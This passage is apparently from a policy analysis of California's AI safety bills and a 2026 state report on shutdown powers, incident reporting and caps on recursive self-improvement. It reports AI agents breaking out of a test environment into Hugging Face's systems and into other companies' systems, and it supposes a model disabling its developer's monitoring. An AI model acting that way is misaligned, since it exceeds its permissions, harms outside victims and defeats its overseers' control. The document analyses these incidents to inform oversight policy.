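Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead, according to Pho. Wiener has a good case on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt, for example because a model acted on its own without a user's request. Officials would still have had to judge whether the risk had increased.

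It is less clear that SB 1047 would have stopped the attack. The bill required developers to be able to shut their models down, but a company can't use that ability against agents if it doesn't know they are misbehaving.

### The new recommendations

On 18 November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, an 85-page report prepared with advice from four outside experts. On 7 December, legislators introduced two bills that overlap with the report. AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covers safety assessments, outside evaluators and emergency orders. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would let the state slow down AI research and development.

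#### State-set standards

A company can comply with SB 53 by honestly publishing a weak safety plan. The agency wants the state to set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. For example, the state could require a developer to prove that its test computers have no route to the internet before it runs agents with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI might have prevented the attack if it had followed such a rule in July.

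A standard for acceptable risk would be much harder to write, because nobody has a reliable way to measure the risk. Most duties also shouldn't apply to all AI companies, since a startup that sells a recipe chatbot doesn't need the same precautions as OpenAI.

The report proposes a better way to identify the biggest developers. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, says that under the proposal, heavy spending on AI research would be enough to make a company a "large frontier developer", whatever its revenue. This would close a gap in SB 53, which misses startups that have billions of dollars from investors but no sales. AVERI's statement appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions to the report.

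#### Independent testing from training onwards

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so an inspection just before public release would not necessarily have caught the problem. The agency wants independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. A verifier inside the company could inspect a test environment before anyone starts the agents.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised this part of the report but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. Those choices could determine whether the system works, as the false pollution reports in Gujarat showed. Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators, so a developer couldn't pick a lenient one. Legislators should also require evaluators to rotate, because one who spends two years beside the same engineers may start to see risks as they do.

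The state can't rely on designated verification organizations yet, because it has until May 2027 to publish the criteria and the organizations will then need time to apply and hire. If legislators make testing compulsory before the organizations are ready, they will need a temporary arrangement.

#### Wider incident reporting

The agency recommends expanding incident reporting, and Newsom had asked about covering loss of control. It is hard to do this without collecting thousands of reports about trivial errors, such as an agent opening the wrong file. One workable test is whether a model entered, without permission, a computer or account belonging to someone outside the company. This test would have covered the July attack, and an engineer could apply it in minutes.

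Legislators shouldn't write a definition that fits only the most recent accident. A model that disabled its developer's monitoring but stayed on the developer's computers could be just as dangerous, so such cases need their own category. Bullock liked the agency's approach on a first reading, but said a lot would depend on the exact legal text.

#### Verified shutdown plans

A developer that discovers a dangerous agent may not know how to stop every copy. The agency would require companies to develop and verify plans for containing a risk and shutting down their models.

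The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics of the similar duty in SB 1047 called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. They are right about copies that other people have downloaded, which the developer can't reach, but SB 1047 exempted those copies. The objection is much weaker for a model on the developer's own computers, although stopping the model might not stop programs that its agents had already started elsewhere.

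An outside verifier could test a developer's shutdown plan with an unannounced drill. The verifier could ask the developer to stop 1,000 test agents, time how long it took to stop the last one, and look for anything the agents had left running. The plan should also cover customers who depend on the model, since a hospital may need a replacement within minutes.

#### Emergency shutdown authority

If a company refuses to use its shutdown plan, SB 53 gives the state no power to force it to do so. The agency wants the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release.

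A mistaken order could cost a company millions of dollars and interrupt services that people need. The company might also argue that California can't control data centers in other states, or that the state gave it no fair chance to contest the order. Legislators could address the last objection by letting officials act at once but requiring a judge to review the order within a few days.

Bullock had expected the "kill switch" proposals to be "kind of silly" but found the advice on emergency powers useful. Using those powers still depends on prompt reporting, because officials must know about an emergency before they can shut down a model.

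#### A cap on recursive self-improvement

The last proposal responds to the danger that AI could train a more powerful successor by itself, which might make progress too fast for people to control. Some people think this could happen as soon as summer 2027. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own AI development, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

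The agency wants the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, and it wants more transparency about automated AI research. Officials could decide when to impose a cap and how strict it would be, though Bullock jokingly described the power as a ban.

The governor's office defines recursive self-improvement as AI designing its successor "without human input". This definition would be easy to evade, because a company could keep one engineer to approve each design and argue that it did not apply. The move toward AI designing its successors is also gradual. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had already helped the company improve the model's training in early 2026.

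SB 27 would regulate computing power instead. Developers would have to publish monthly reports, subject to independent verification, on how they divide their computing resources among research, risk reduction and customers. The Office of Emergency Services could limit the resources used for frontier research, delay the internal use of models that automate that research, and require developers to use a minimum share of their computing resources to reduce risk.

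Computing power is easier to measure than human input, but a company can get around a limit on the share it uses for research by buying more chips. Under a 40 percent limit, a company with one million chips could use 400,000 for research. If it bought another million, it could use 800,000. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a close reading of the two bills, says that SB 27 could also allow limits on the speed of progress or on capabilities themselves. Companies couldn't get around these limits by buying chips, but the state would have to measure capabilities reliably.

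A cap would give companies a reason to label research as customer service or move it out of California. It would not slow foreign developers, so the state should explain what it would do if they caught up.

### What changed after 2024

SB 53 left out many of SB 1047's stricter requirements, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. The new report brings back two of them, outside checks and a shutdown capability, and in some ways goes beyond SB 1047.

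| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | First panel (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | State report (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | Developer, subject to a legal duty of reasonable care | Left to legislators | Developer | State sets the minimum |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Recommended, without a detailed scheme | Not required | Required from training to deployment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No specific proposal | Not required | Verified plans, and state power to order one |
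| Incident reports | Increased risk of critical harm is enough | Start with a narrow definition, then widen it | Mostly require actual harm | Wider definition |
| AI that builds AI | No specific limit | No specific proposal | Risk summaries cover internal use | State power to set a cap |

New evidence explains much of the shift. In 2025 the first panel cited laboratory tests in which researchers tempted models to misbehave. By November 2026, models had broken into real companies' systems. These break-ins are a strong reason for better containment and wider reporting. The case for capping recursive self-improvement depends more on forecasts, although evidence is growing that AI speeds up AI research.

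Newsom's questions also help explain why the report relies heavily on independent verification organizations. He asked the first group for general guidance, but he asked the second about four measures, three of which gave these organizations a role. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four advisers, specializes in new ways to regulate AI, which probably contributed too.

The politics had begun to change before the incidents. ARI's November 2025 critique quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". By September 2026, his executive order cited AI company leaders who wanted stricter rules. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order also revived the "kill switch" Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Newsom has also contrasted the new plan with the approach of President Trump, whom he accuses of leaving regulation to the companies.

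California never fully tried the first panel's "trust but verify" approach, so the incidents did not disprove it. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices, but legislators removed the audits that would have checked those practices. The panel had recommended outside assessment and suggested letting agencies widen the definition of an incident, both of which would have been useful in July.

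*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on how to implement SB 53, appeared eight days before the state's report. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say California still needs stronger outside evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. The state agency identified the same three problems.

The two reports differ more on who should decide what is safe. Carnegie would let companies design their own risk management and have the government verify their claims, while the agency wants the state to set minimum standards. Carnegie's warning about entrenching ineffective policies applies most to the cap on recursive self-improvement, which nobody has tried, but it is a weak reason to delay a better reporting rule. Under either approach, officials would still have to answer practical questions that Carnegie raises,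 such as how detailed a safety framework should be and which incident reports need attention first.

### Reactions, and the next governor

The governor's collection of reactions contains praise from safety groups and policy specialists. Their comments on details are useful, but the collection doesn't show how widely people support the plan. Some of the groups also have a stake in the plan. AVERI, for instance, wants frontier AI audits to become universal.

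At least two of the four advisers publicly supported the effort. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) quotes Alondra Nelson, who accused large technology companies of a "cavalier attitude toward risk". Rob Reich said that a frontier developer's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models. Neither statement covered the proposals one by one.

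Microsoft has taken a fairly similar position. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that governments will need to define safe AI development in law in 2027. A Microsoft white paper calls for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, government evaluation of advanced models, and graduated safeguards on automated AI research, according to Newsweek. Microsoft is supporting binding rules in principle, which is easier than supporting a particular California bill.

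Mowshowitz, a commentator who worries about catastrophic risks from AI, strongly endorses AB 1 if legislators fix its technical problems. He also supports SB 27, though he expects "some very good objections" to its main provisions. A year earlier, he would not have endorsed a bill like it because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. That fear is still reasonable, but he now thinks waiting is more dangerous because fully automated AI research could be less than a year away.

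Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode AI Action, which sponsors both bills, wrote that AI accidents could soon become the leading cause of death. The break-ins of 2026 are good evidence that companies can lose control of their agents, but they fall far short of supporting her prediction.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will have more influence over the result. In September, neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent would commit to firm AI safety policies, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence*, Becerra's campaign promised "firm guardrails around real harms" and a process that would include industry without being captured by it.

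After winning in November, Becerra became much more specific, promising to move quickly to put safety standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. His statement did not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement, though he said he would "calibrate further" according to the evidence. AB 1 therefore fits his promises better than SB 27.

On 1 December Newsom said he planned an executive order to help agencies prepare for the new laws before the legislature passes them. Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom would prefer a special session, so that the laws could take effect immediately, but that the decision to call one would probably fall to Becerra. Preparing early could save months, though some of the work may go to waste if legislators change the bills. Congress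 could also block parts of the legislation. Representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor for AI laws, but a separate draft she wrote with Jay Obernolte would suspend state rules on AI development for three years.

### Building reviews into a rule

About five months passed between the attack on Hugging Face and the introduction of AB 1. California could have responded sooner if SB 53 had included a way to revise its definition of an incident. The law requires yearly advice on which developers it should cover, but no similar review of what they must report.

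A government can avoid this by writing a review clause for each guardrail when it adopts the rule. The clause below is an invented example for incident reporting:

| Part of the clause | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Officials learn within 72 hours when an AI agent enters an outsider's computer without permission |
| Measure | The share of known break-ins that officials heard about from the developer before the victim or the press told them |
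| Review date | Every six months, with a public report |
| Trigger for a stricter rule | A serious incident falls outside the definition; the agency must explain why within 30 days |
| Trigger for a looser rule | For a full year, more than 90 percent of reports require no action |
| Power to act | The agency can change the definition for up to 12 months; the legislature must vote to make the change permanent |

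Fixed review dates help with slow changes, such as a computing threshold gradually becoming outdated, while triggers help when something sudden happens two weeks after the last review. Under SB 27, the state would adjust its research limits every quarter for the five fastest-moving labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Quarterly changes suit a fast-moving field, but companies may struggle to plan a training run that lasts longer than three months.

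The company that a rule restricts shouldn't control when the rule is reviewed. If a review begins only when a developer declares an emergency, the developer has a reason not to declare one. Reports from victims, outside researchers and foreign regulators should also be able to start a review.

Temporary powers let an agency fix an obvious gap without giving it permanent control over the law. They need limits, such as a ban on raising fines or adding unrelated duties. Legislators should also decide what happens if they miss the deadline for a vote. For a reporting rule, the safer default is to keep the wider definition until they vote, because a few unnecessary reports do less harm than another unreported attack.

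Reviewers also need to look for successes. If a monitoring system stops ten agents from leaving a test environment, there may be no incident to report, and nobody outside the company will know. Reviewers who study only accidents could therefore abolish a safeguard that works. Developers should record near misses, and independent verifiers should check a sample of these records and run occasional unannounced drills.
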